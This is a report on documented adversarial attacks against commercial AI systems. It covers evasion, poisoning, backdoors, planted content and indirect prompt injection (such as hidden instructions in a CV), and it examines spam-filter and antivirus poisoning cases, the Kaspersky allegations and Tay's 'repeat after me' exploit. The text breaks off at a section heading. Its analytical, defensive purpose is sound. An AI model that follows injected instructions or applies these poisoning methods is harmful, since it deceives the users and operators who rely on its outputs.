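# Adversarial attacks on commercial AI systems: documented incidents and what they show about dependence on data

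## How AI systems depend on data, and what counts as a documented attack

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an attempt to make it give wrong or harmful results by tampering with the data it learns from or processes. Spammers, fraudsters, pranksters and security researchers have all attacked commercial products this way. Adversarial machine learning, the academic field that studies these attacks, is large. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, reports that the field produced more than 11,000 preprints between 2021 and July 2024. The public record of attacks carried out for real gain or harm is much smaller and less orderly.

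These attacks are possible because machine-learning products depend on data. Their makers write the learning code, but much of the products' behavior comes from data that the makers did not write and may not be able to inspect.

### How data sets behaviour

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might separate spam from ordinary mail, malicious files from harmless ones, or one person's face from other people's. Its makers collect examples and label each with the right answer, rather than writing the sorting rules themselves. These pairs (x, y) of inputs and labels form the training data D. The model is a function f with internal settings θ, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts to make the total error over D small.

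A toy spam filter has one weight for each word, and it learns these weights from labeled messages instead of having a person choose them. Training has given "winner" a weight of 3 and "free" a weight of 2, because both words appeared mostly in messages labeled "spam". "Regards" has −1 and "meeting" −2, because they appeared mostly in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and sends any message that scores above 3 to the junk folder. A message with "free" and "winner" scores 5, so the filter blocks it.

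A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gets its behaviour in the same general way but from far more data. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the web. They then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. When somebody uses the product, the software around the model often supplies more text. It may fetch documents or web pages for the model to answer from, a step known as retrieval, or it may open the user's emails and files. The question, the operator's instructions and the fetched material all reach the model as one long sequence. Training gives the model a tendency to act on the user's words and treat the rest as material, but the code does not enforce that separation.

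So there are three points at which an outsider can tamper:

- Training data: the examples from which developers compute a model's settings, before a release or between releases. An attacker can reach it by publishing something where developers collect.
- Feedback data: the reports, ratings and conversations that flow back from users and change the system's later behaviour. Every click on a "report spam" button adds a little. An attacker needs an account, or a great many accounts.
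- What the system reads in use: the photograph at a face check, the attachment that a virus scanner examines, the web page that an assistant opens. The attacker needs no influence on training at all.

### The main kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters an input so that an unchanged model gets it wrong. If f is the fixed model, x an input, y the right answer and d a small change that the attacker makes, the attack succeeds when

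f(x + d) ≠ y

although f(x) = y. For a photograph, d is a slight shift in the values of some pixels. For the toy filter it is a few extra words: the spammer adds "regards" and "meeting", the score drops from 5 to 2, and the message arrives. "Small" has no single definition. Vassilev and colleagues speak of inputs that stay similar to the original by some measure of distance; for a spammer it is enough that the advertisement still sells.

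A poisoning attack changes the model itself. The developers unknowingly fit f to the clean data D together with the attacker's data P, so the settings that minimise the error differ from those they would have got from D alone. Suppose the toy filter learns from its users, and the spammer opens a few hundred accounts that repeatedly mark harmless messages containing the word "winner" as "not spam". The next round of training lowers the weight of "winner" from 3 to 0.5, so the original message now scores 2.5 and gets through unaltered. The change affects all the mail the filter handles, so the poisoner does not have to disguise every message, as an evader does, and rival spammers benefit too.

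Poisoning has variants that matter for judging real cases. An attacker may want the filter to pass one particular message, which Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning, or to block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off, which they class as an attack on availability. Some attackers can't control the labels, for instance when the company's own staff assign them, and must use correctly labeled examples that still push the model the wrong way.

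A backdoor is a behaviour, planted in a model by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a spam filter might work normally except that it delivers any message whose signature contains one odd phrase. Ordinary testing will probably miss this, since testers do not know the phrase. The attacker has to get poisoned examples into the training data and later show the trigger to the finished system. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the system's input.

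Two further kinds of attack apply to AI systems that look things up. Planted content is material published so that an AI system will find it and repeat it. For example, a plumber plants content if he publishes several "independent" rankings of local plumbers, each with his own firm at the top, expecting a search assistant to recommend him because of them. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions, rather than false claims, in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. A job applicant might add an instruction to a CV, in white text on a white page, for any AI system to rate the candidate highly. The recruiter then sees a normal CV and an enthusiastic AI summary.

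Neither trick changes the model, but the same page could do so if developers later collect it as training data. Writers also define "data poisoning" differently. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, uses the term for tampering with training sets, ready-made models or the sources that systems consult. A narrower definition covers only attacks that change the model.

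How much the attacker knows also matters. With white-box access, the attacker knows the training data, the model's structure and its settings. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. There is a wide range of cases in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its settings. Researchers often assume white-box access to test a system against the worst case, which is sensible for designing defences. But that assumption is a poor guide to what a fraudster can do to a commercial product through its public website, so Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as more practical.

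### What sets these attacks apart from hacking and from plain bad data

In ordinary hacking, the attacker exploits a mistake in code or configuration, or steals a password. Engineers can usually find and correct the mistake. When the spammer's message gets past the toy filter, the program has run as intended, so there is no faulty line to correct. The company can retrain the filter or add a second check, but it cannot prove that no other wording will get through. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. The machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs, and engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice.

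The attacker's route also differs. Hershkovitz points out that classic cyber operations usually require access to a protected system, while poisoning can exploit ordinary practice, because developers collect public data and reuse other people's models. The attacker only has to leave poisoned data or models where developers will pick them up. An intruder who breaks into a company's servers and swaps the training files combines both kinds of attack. Such cases count as data attacks to the extent that the harm came from what the model learned.

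Ordinary bad data is harder to distinguish from an attack. Training sets contain wrong labels, outdated facts and lopsided samples that nobody put there on purpose, and an assistant can repeat a satirical article that its author never meant for a machine. Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures outside their taxonomy. An attack requires intent, which the data alone may not reveal. If two thousand people report a newsletter as spam because they cannot find the unsubscribe link, the effect on the filter is the same as if a competitor had organised the reports. Calling it an attack requires evidence about the people involved, such as coordinated accounts, a forum thread, a confession or a court file.

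### Grades of evidence

That evidence varies a great deal from case to case. Four grades keep the main differences in view:

- Attack in use: somebody attacked a deployed system in pursuit of a real gain or harm.
- Live-product test: researchers or journalists attacked a deployed product to show that the attack works.
- Laboratory demonstration: researchers showed the attack only on models or datasets that they controlled.
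- Disputed allegation: somebody reports an attack in use, but the operator denies it or the published evidence does not settle the matter.

The grades describe what is known about an event, not how dangerous the method is. A test on a live product can expose a worse weakness than a petty fraud does, but it shows only that the product was vulnerable to the attack on the day of the test, not whether anyone else ever tried it. A laboratory demonstration shows even less about products, because the researchers chose the model and gave themselves access to it.

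Hershkovitz's primer shows the problem with mixing these grades, since two of the four examples it lists as prominent real-world cases are research. The other two are Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that members of the public turned abusive in 2016, and the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places material where AI systems may pick it up. The entry on Wikipedia and LAION, a public index of images for training, concerns research into how an attacker could tamper with such sources. The entry on the blood thinner warfarin describes a 2018 academic experiment in which researchers added false records to a dataset of patients and doses and measured how inaccurate their own models' predictions became.

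Hershkovitz writes that tampering of this sort could have life-critical consequences, which is reasonable as a claim about what might happen. But no clinic used those models and no patient took those doses. A hospital manager who sees the experiment in a list of real-world cases will naturally conclude that somebody has already poisoned a medical system. A sceptic who looks it up and finds an experiment may dismiss Tay as well, which would also be a mistake. Perhaps two of the list's four entries are evidence of what attackers have done.

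### The public records

No public body keeps a count of attacks on AI systems. Three records come closest, and each collects something different.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. It is the only one of the three devoted to attacks. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) said it bases ATLAS on observations of real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), MITRE's research partnership with industry, described a later batch of case studies in much the same way. An ATLAS case study can therefore be a real attack, such as a fraud against a tax authority's face check, or an exercise by a security firm.

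Companies and researchers propose the cases, and security vendors have an obvious interest in doing so. Trend Micro announced that it had contributed a case study of how a compromised supplier "could" poison a model's development pipeline, which describes a possible attack rather than an actual one. Yet Vectra AI, another security vendor, described the catalogue in *MITRE ATLAS explained* as having 42 "real-world case studies" in November 2025. That is the latest dated total available, up from 33 in September. The total is probably higher now, because Cunningham and Dotter (2026) reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the catalogue had moved to monthly releases and that the project behind much of its recent growth had contributed more than 20 case studies.

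MITRE has begun to separate the evidence by giving each technique a "maturity" label, according to its *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. These labels roughly correspond to laboratory demonstration, live-product test and attack in use, but a "realistic" system need not be a commercial product. The label also applies to the technique rather than to each case study, so a single real incident makes a technique "realized" even though every other case study of it may be a test.

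Some of what MITRE learns never reaches the public catalogue. MITRE opened a separate channel where anyone can report an incident, and it passes the anonymised details to a closed group of trusted contributors (MITRE, 2024). Companies may well report more freely this way, but outsiders cannot check or count what they report.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, has a much wider scope. It covers harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part, from voice-cloning scams to a self-driving bus that hits a wall. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article or an official document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The database's *About* page, as it stood in July 2026, credited one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, and the next entry, all anonymous submitters combined, with 156. The database's contents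 therefore depend heavily on what a very small staff comes across.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to record public allegations of harm without ruling on every factual claim, so an entry does not establish that the event happened as described. An incident must still involve an actual event. Editors class theoretical attacks separately as "issues" and normally exclude security demonstrations that led to no harm. For example, Vassilev and colleagues include stop signs that a model misclassified as speed-limit signs among their "well-known cases", but the database's editors classed a report about altered street signs as "not an incident" because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

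Under the guide, an event does not usually qualify as a near harm if the system's own safeguard stopped it. The database therefore includes few attacks that a filter caught, and it cannot include backdoors that nobody has discovered. As a result, researchers cannot use it to calculate what share of attempted attacks succeed.

The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) listed more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incidents for May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. By mid-November, the highest number on the home page was 1828. These serial numbers only approximate the total because editors sometimes merge duplicates.

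The largest record by far is the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It held about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service gathers more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated news. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It does not yet take submissions, but it is developing a form for them.

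The monitor's categories are so broad that its entries for 10 November 2026 include job cuts at an airline and a company's lobbying over data-centre parts. Its total is therefore almost useless for measuring attacks on AI systems, though its entries can lead readers to news reports missing from the smaller records. The monitor also has the weakness it might help to document, because it is a set of language models whose output depends on text that the operator did not write and does not check.

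## 2004–2020: Spam filters and antivirus programs misled by the reports they learned from

Spam filters were among the first machine-learning products that ordinary people used every day, and they learned almost entirely from data supplied by outsiders. Strangers wrote the messages, and webmail users supplied many of the labels by clicking "report spam" or "not spam". Antivirus companies also relied on outsiders. Anybody could send them suspicious files, and some companies adopted their rivals' verdicts on those files.

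### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

A Bayesian spam filter works out from the words in a message how likely the message is to be spam. The result runs from 0, certainly legitimate, to 1, certainly spam, as Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, describe it. The filter gets there by counting. For each word w it keeps the share of past spam messages that contained w, written P(w | spam), and the share of past good messages that did, written P(w | good). If it treats spam and good mail as equally likely before looking at the words (equal priors), Bayes' rule gives

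P(spam | w) = P(w | spam) / (P(w | spam) + P(w | good))

Suppose "refinance" appears in 80 of 100 spam messages and in 5 of 100 good ones. Its spam probability is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 0.94.

Now a spammer gets 60 more spam messages containing "refinance" into the training data, falsely labeled as good. The filter's good pile grows to 160 messages, and 65 of them contain the word, a share of 0.41. With the spam pile unchanged, the word's spam probability falls to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.41), or about 0.66.

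The effect of that drop depends on the rest of the message. The simplest Bayesian filters multiply the odds for each word. A probability of 0.94 means odds of 16 to 1 in favour of spam, and 0.66 means about 2 to 1. If the message also contains a word that is four times as common in good mail as in spam, the combined odds fall from 4 to 1 before the poisoning (a probability of 0.8) to about 1 to 2 after it (0.33). A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 would therefore block the message before the poisoning and deliver it afterward. However, the spammer had to influence a large share of the training messages, 60 of 260 (23%).

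An attack in the opposite direction needs no false labels. Suppose "invoice" appears in 5 of 100 spam messages and 40 of 100 good ones, which gives it a spam probability of 0.11. The attacker sends 60 spam messages that contain "invoice", and the recipients correctly mark them as spam. The word now appears in 65 of 160 spam messages and its probability rises to 0.50, so it no longer counts in a message's favour. If the attacker does this to enough ordinary words, the filter starts sending real invoices to the junk folder.

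### Tests on POPFile and SpamBayes

In the early 2000s the industry disagreed about whether poisoning Bayesian spam filters worked in practice. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinions followed commercial interest. Two companies that sold non-Bayesian filters said that poisoning worked, and a company that sold a Bayesian filter said that it had little effect. Paul Graham, the programmer who popularised Bayesian filtering, had argued in 2002 that spammers could not guess the words that count most in a message's favour, because the names of a user's friends and the vocabulary of the user's job differ from person to person.

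Graham-Cumming, who worked on the free Bayesian filter POPFile, presented two tests at a conference in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the altered messages. In the second, each message also carried a tiny remote image that loaded when the recipient opened it, which showed the imaginary spammer that the message had got through. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in the messages that got through, and after 10,000 messages to a single user he had a small set of words that would get spam past POPFile. Blocking remote images was enough to prevent this attack.

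Graham-Cumming called both tests "poisoning", but they were evasion attacks because they changed the message. Several other studies he reviewed also tested evasion. In 2004, Wittel and Wu got spam past the filter SpamBayes by adding 50 common English words to each message, though critics objected that their test emails lacked most of the header information that such filters use. The same method did not work against another filter, CRM-114. A 2004 study by Stern, Mason and Shepherd did involve poisoning. They added common words to the spam used for training, and precision (the share of messages classified as spam that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

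In 2006 Graham-Cumming added a poisoning attack of his own. A word's P(w | spam) is the number of spam messages that contain it divided by the number of all spam messages, so an attacker can lower it for every word at once by inflating the total. He sent the filter a flood of spam messages that each contained one meaningless eight-letter word. The filter retrained itself automatically on its own classifications, so it added each of these messages to its spam total. The share of real spam it caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. But the attack needed 341,700 junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and an operator could defeat it by deleting rarely seen words. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

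Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to make the filter block so much good mail that people would switch it off. They showed that an attacker with this goal could do far better than one trying to get spam delivered.

The researchers attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It gives each word a spam score, moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, and combines the most informative scores into one for the whole message. Two thresholds divide mail into good, unsure and spam. The researchers assumed that an organisation would retrain the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff received. They also assumed that the attacker could send email but not control its headers, and that the organisation would correctly label all the attacker's messages as spam.

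SpamBayes scores each word separately, and a message's score never falls when one of its words becomes more suspicious. So the attacker does best by including every word that might appear in legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues approximated that list with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and then with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. The Usenet list added slang and common misspellings. They tested both on a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the mail of the energy company Enron.

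With the Usenet list, 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

The 1% figure makes the attack look a little easier than it was, as the researchers pointed out, because their emails were enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail combined, so even at 1% the attacker's words would outnumber the genuine ones by about three to one. A mail administrator might well notice messages of that size.

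A second version of the attack targeted one particular future email. In the researchers' example, a contractor wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client and sends the client spam full of the rival's product and staff names. The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained the filter on a clean inbox of 5,000 messages plus 300 attack emails. When the attacker could guess only 30% of a target's words, the attack still changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

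To defend against these attacks, the researchers trained small filters with and without each new message, compared their mistakes on a sample of known mail, and rejected any message that did clear damage. In a test that included 120 ordinary spam messages, this caught every dictionary email and rejected none of the ordinary spam. It failed against the attack on a single email because that attack harms a message that has not arrived yet, so testing on old mail does not reveal the damage. Another defence, which adjusted the thresholds to fit the shifted scores, kept good mail out of the spam folder but classed nearly all spam as "unsure".

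This was a laboratory demonstration that a popular learning method could break under a small number of correctly labeled messages.

### False "not spam" reports at Hotmail

The first well-described real-world attack became public in June 2010, when Microsoft sued a Connecticut man, Boris Mizhen, and others over spam sent to its webmail service Hotmail. According to Microsoft's announcement of the suit, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their own spam as legitimate. The spammer first sent his advertisement to accounts he controlled, where his workers opened the junk folder and clicked "not spam", and then sent it to everybody else. In a blog post, Microsoft (2010) compared this to Bayesian poisoning but admitted that the term did not quite fit.

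The complaint also describes how the false clicks misled Microsoft's staff as well as its software. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that the accounts moved up to 200,000 messages a day out of junk folders. An associate of Mizhen then cited those statistics to Microsoft as proof that customers wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it.

Ready-made Hotmail accounts were also cheap. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) cites a price from the complaint of $15 per thousand, or $15,000 for a million. The defendants had also allegedly enrolled in Microsoft's programmes for bulk senders under false pretences, which gave them detailed data on how Hotmail was handling their mail. Graham-Cumming's imaginary spammer had needed hidden images to get that kind of feedback.

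These are a plaintiff's allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. He had settled an earlier spam suit by Microsoft for $2 million. But the complaint embarrasses Microsoft, which had little reason to invent a story in which a spammer persuaded its staff to unblock him.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at another large webmail provider and found the same practice. Spammers used networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the computers sending it operate for longer before the provider blocked them. The researchers' detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as probably compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The study is better evidence than the lawsuit that such attacks were common, because it draws on the voting records themselves.

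### Gmail's account of attempts to skew its filter

Gmail relied on the same two buttons. *The War Against Spam*, an early description by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that the system gave each sender a reputation score based on how much spam came from them. Many users hardly ever clicked either button, and few checked their spam folder for mistakes. With so few honest reports, false ones could have more effect on a sender's score.

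Hearn (2014), who had spent more than four years on Gmail's abuse team, described the resulting dilemma in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*. Gmail's reputation score was a moving average from 0 to 100, in which users' clicks counted for much more than the filter's own verdicts so that the filter could correct its errors. This requires a great many users, so accounts have to be free, but then spammers can open accounts and mark their own mail as legitimate, which Hearn wrote was "not a theoretical problem." Google responded by making accounts expensive for anyone who needed thousands of them, using phone checks and detecting automated sign-ups. By Hearn's account, the black-market price of a thousand Gmail accounts roughly quadrupled from about $25.

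Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on Google's experience, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw off the Gmail filter. There were at least four large-scale attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that organised groups thought the attack worth trying on one of the world's largest mail services, but he does not say how far any attempt succeeded, so it supports no conclusion about how much spam got through. He may also have missed slower attempts, since a spammer who submits false reports at a modest rate would look much like a careless user.

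Bursztein recommends several defences, including keeping any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. The operator can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. A cap does little against someone with a million accounts, so it depends on the kind of work Hearn described.

The operator should also compare each newly trained classifier with the one it will replace. Engineers can run both on the same live mail while applying only the old one's verdicts, try the new one on a fraction of users, or test both on past mail. If the new version passes a lot of mail that the old one blocked, they should find out why before releasing it. Finally, Bursztein advises keeping a fixed "golden" set of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly before release.

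These checks should catch a broad shift in the filter, but they have the same weakness as the Berkeley defence. If false reports change the verdict on just one sender, and the test set contains nothing from that sender, the new version will pass.

### Reports as a weapon against others

Bursztein distinguishes spammers who vouch for themselves from people who use false reports to harm others, a practice he calls feedback weaponisation. In 2017, a group of users of the message board 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's mobile app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Hearn mentioned in passing that rivals interfered with one another in a similar way on Google's advertising system.

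The CNN case is a borderline example of an attack on machine learning because averaging star ratings does not involve a learned model. Bursztein does not say how far the app fell. The case is still relevant because machine learning systems can learn from the same ratings, and because the attackers needed no skill.

Bursztein reports countless cases in which attackers bought fake popularity for content that was not theirs, either to hide their own among it or to get an innocent user penalised for cheating. He therefore advises operators not to assume that whoever benefits from fake "likes" paid for them. He also warns against letting reports trigger punishment automatically, and says operators should first judge whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other signals.

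### Antivirus verdicts that spread by copying

VirusTotal was the antivirus companies' equivalent of the "not spam" button. Anyone can upload a file to the website and see which companies' scanners flag it. VirusTotal also shares the files and results with the companies, which helps them find new malware quickly but also lets a company flag a file simply because others have.

Antivirus companies had a commercial reason to copy one another's detections. As Kaspersky Lab's *On the way to better testing* explains, computer magazines ranked antivirus products on hundreds of thousands of sample files. Testers could not check that many by hand, so for much of the collection they assumed that a file was malicious if several scanners flagged it. A product that correctly passed a harmless file therefore lost marks if several other scanners had wrongly flagged it.

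A German computer magazine tested how far the copying went. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky Lab then repeated the experiment for a press event in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Within ten days, all ten files with false detections were being flagged by other companies, with as many as 14 companies flagging the same file.

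Some evidence weakens that result. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), by a competitor that had not flagged the files, pointed out that several companies had detected only one or two of the ten, which does not look like wholesale copying. Kaspersky Lab conceded that some of the detections probably came from overcautious scanning rules, and that its own products had in some cases followed other companies' detections. But in Kaspersky Lab's *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement, researchers from the two companies agreed on the main finding, that false detections can spread from one product to the next.

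Dr.Web, Kaspersky Lab's main competitor in Russia, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were harmless. He said that seven products flagged the files at once and half of all products did a week later, but that Dr.Web itself had never flagged them. If Dr.Web never did, the first seven detections were ordinary mistakes, and only the later spread points to copying.

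Both companies have acknowledged these tests on live products. The tests used files that no customer needed, so false alarms about those files did no damage.

### The doctored files of 2012 and 2013

In November 2012 Kaspersky Lab's products began to flag three widely used legitimate programs as malicious: the client for the gaming platform Steam, the game centre of the Russian company Mail.ru, and QQ, a chat program from the Chinese company Tencent. According to *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, by the company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), an unknown party had for several months been sending in copies of these programs, through VirusTotal and similar channels, with malicious code inserted exactly where automatic analysis would look for it. Kaspersky Lab's systems correctly judged the copies malicious and stored several dozen of them in the company's database. When the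 programs' makers released updated versions, these closely resembled the stored files, so the scanner flagged them too.

As in the Berkeley experiments, every example was correctly labelled and still pushed the system towards blocking something harmless. This also counts against Sharov's view that a company which analyses every file for itself will never be fooled. Kaspersky Lab had analysed these files, but went wrong when it generalised from them.

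Reuters' *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (2015) gives the fullest account of the attacks on other companies. In March 2013 customers called Microsoft because its antivirus program had quarantined software that their printers needed. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, took about six hours to find the cause. Somebody had added bad code to a copy of the printer file, Microsoft had classed the copy as malicious, and its program then quarantined the genuine file because the two were so similar. Over the following months his team found thousands of good files altered in this way. Avast found a range of altered network drivers. AVG's former technology chief said bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four a year, for about four years until early 2013.

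Several competitors described the same technique, and those at Microsoft, Avast and AVG did so before Reuters told them of any allegation about who was responsible. This is therefore a well-supported case of an attack used in practice, and a rare one in which a poisoned detection system disrupted customers' computers. The extent of the damage is harder to establish because antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons, and companies often catch them after only a few customers have noticed.

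Kaspersky Lab upgraded its detection algorithms, and AVG set up filters to screen out the doctored samples. According to Reuters, companies also became less willing to accept a competitor's verdict as final. "Our systems were based on trust," Batchelder said. He told his staff not to spend time finding the culprit. In October 2013 the leading companies met privately in Berlin to exchange information. Some attendees suspected another antivirus company, while others thought a capable malware author might be testing how to evade the main products.

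### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015 two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab told Reuters that the company had secretly induced false alarms in rivals' antivirus software on and off for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish companies that he thought were copying his products. According to them, staff spent weeks or months at a time taking apart competitors' software to learn how to fool it, then inserted bad code into common files and uploaded them anonymously to VirusTotal.

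Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the allegations "meritless and simply false". It acknowledged the 2010 experiment, which it had publicised at the time, and said it had been a victim itself in 2012.

Two weeks later Reuters published a second story, based on emails. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to Rub Out Rival, E-mail Shows*, Eugene Kaspersky told subordinates in one 2009 email to attack AVG by "rubbing them out in the outhouse", a phrase borrowed from Vladimir Putin. Reuters quoted another email, dated 23 July 2009, about a growing desire "to smack them with their falses". The company replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and that Reuters had taken the supposed statements out of context.

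The dates fit the allegation fairly well. AVG's trouble came in waves over four years, ending in early 2013, so it would have begun in about 2009, the year of the emails. But many people in the industry knew when the attacks had happened, and a threat in an email, even a genuine one, is not proof that anyone carried it out. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer files. Sharov, a competitor with no obvious reason to defend Kaspersky Lab, was not convinced that the company had deliberately attacked anyone, and he questioned the timing of the sources.

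There is good evidence that the attacks happened, but Kaspersky Lab's responsibility for them remains a disputed allegation. Its admitted experiment shows that the company understood how false detections spread, but by 2010 the rest of the industry understood this too.

### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes a later VirusTotal case, reported by researchers at the security company McAfee. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, the researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples contained equivalent strings of text, and AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, adds that they all had the same compile time, the recorded time at which a program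 was built. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code to make many variants of one original file.

Many of the mutants would not run. Several antivirus companies nevertheless began to classify them as members of the ransomware family, according to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of MITRE's record. It credits the finding to Christiaan Beek of McAfee and concludes that the mutants poisoned the data from which machine-learning models learn to recognise the family. A model that learns from enough broken variants may come to associate the family with features that working copies do not share, and it could then miss real ransomware or flag harmless files.

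The evidence that any company's model got worse is thin. Companies did label broken files as ransomware, but the label was arguably right, since the files derived from ransomware. The harm to the models is inferred, with no missed infection or false alarm to support it. ATLAS classes the case as an incident and lists the actor as unknown, which leaves the motive unknown as well. The pattern fits a deliberate attempt to corrupt training data, but it fits equally well with a malware author testing which scanners a mutation tool's variants would get past, a form of evasion that researchers have also used against machine-learning antivirus products.

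## 2016–2025: Chatbots that repeated what users fed them

A chatbot that takes its words from the public can publish the results of an attack under its maker's name, whereas the damage is mostly hidden when false reports mislead a spam filter. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. The evidence that anyone poisoned Tay is weak, even though it has become the standard example of a poisoned AI system.

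### Tay's sixteen hours online

Tay was an experiment in casual conversation, with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. Microsoft built it on the technology behind XiaoIce, its popular Chinese chatbot. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users reacted to Tay, explains that both bots could store conversations, search them for a similar exchange and rank the possible answers. Microsoft also trained Tay partly on the banter of improvisational comedians.

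In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of the company's research division, wrote that before releasing Tay, Microsoft had put in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay had prepared responses on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a police officer had put in a chokehold. But Ingram reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) that Microsoft had apparently not filtered specific terms such as racist labels.

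Users of 4chan's politics board opened a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed what followed on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). For several hours, the users baited the bot more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat anything written after the words "repeat after me", and instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later.

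Users also exploited a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that they sent the chatbot pictures of Hitler.

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, roughly 100 a minute, so no team could have read them all beforehand. The chatbot went offline just after midnight, and Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets.

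Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. It first said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". A spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Lee then wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He apologised and took full responsibility for the oversight, but did not identify the vulnerability. Almost a week later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on while working on it and soon had to take it down again, according to Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016).

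### Whether Tay learned from its users

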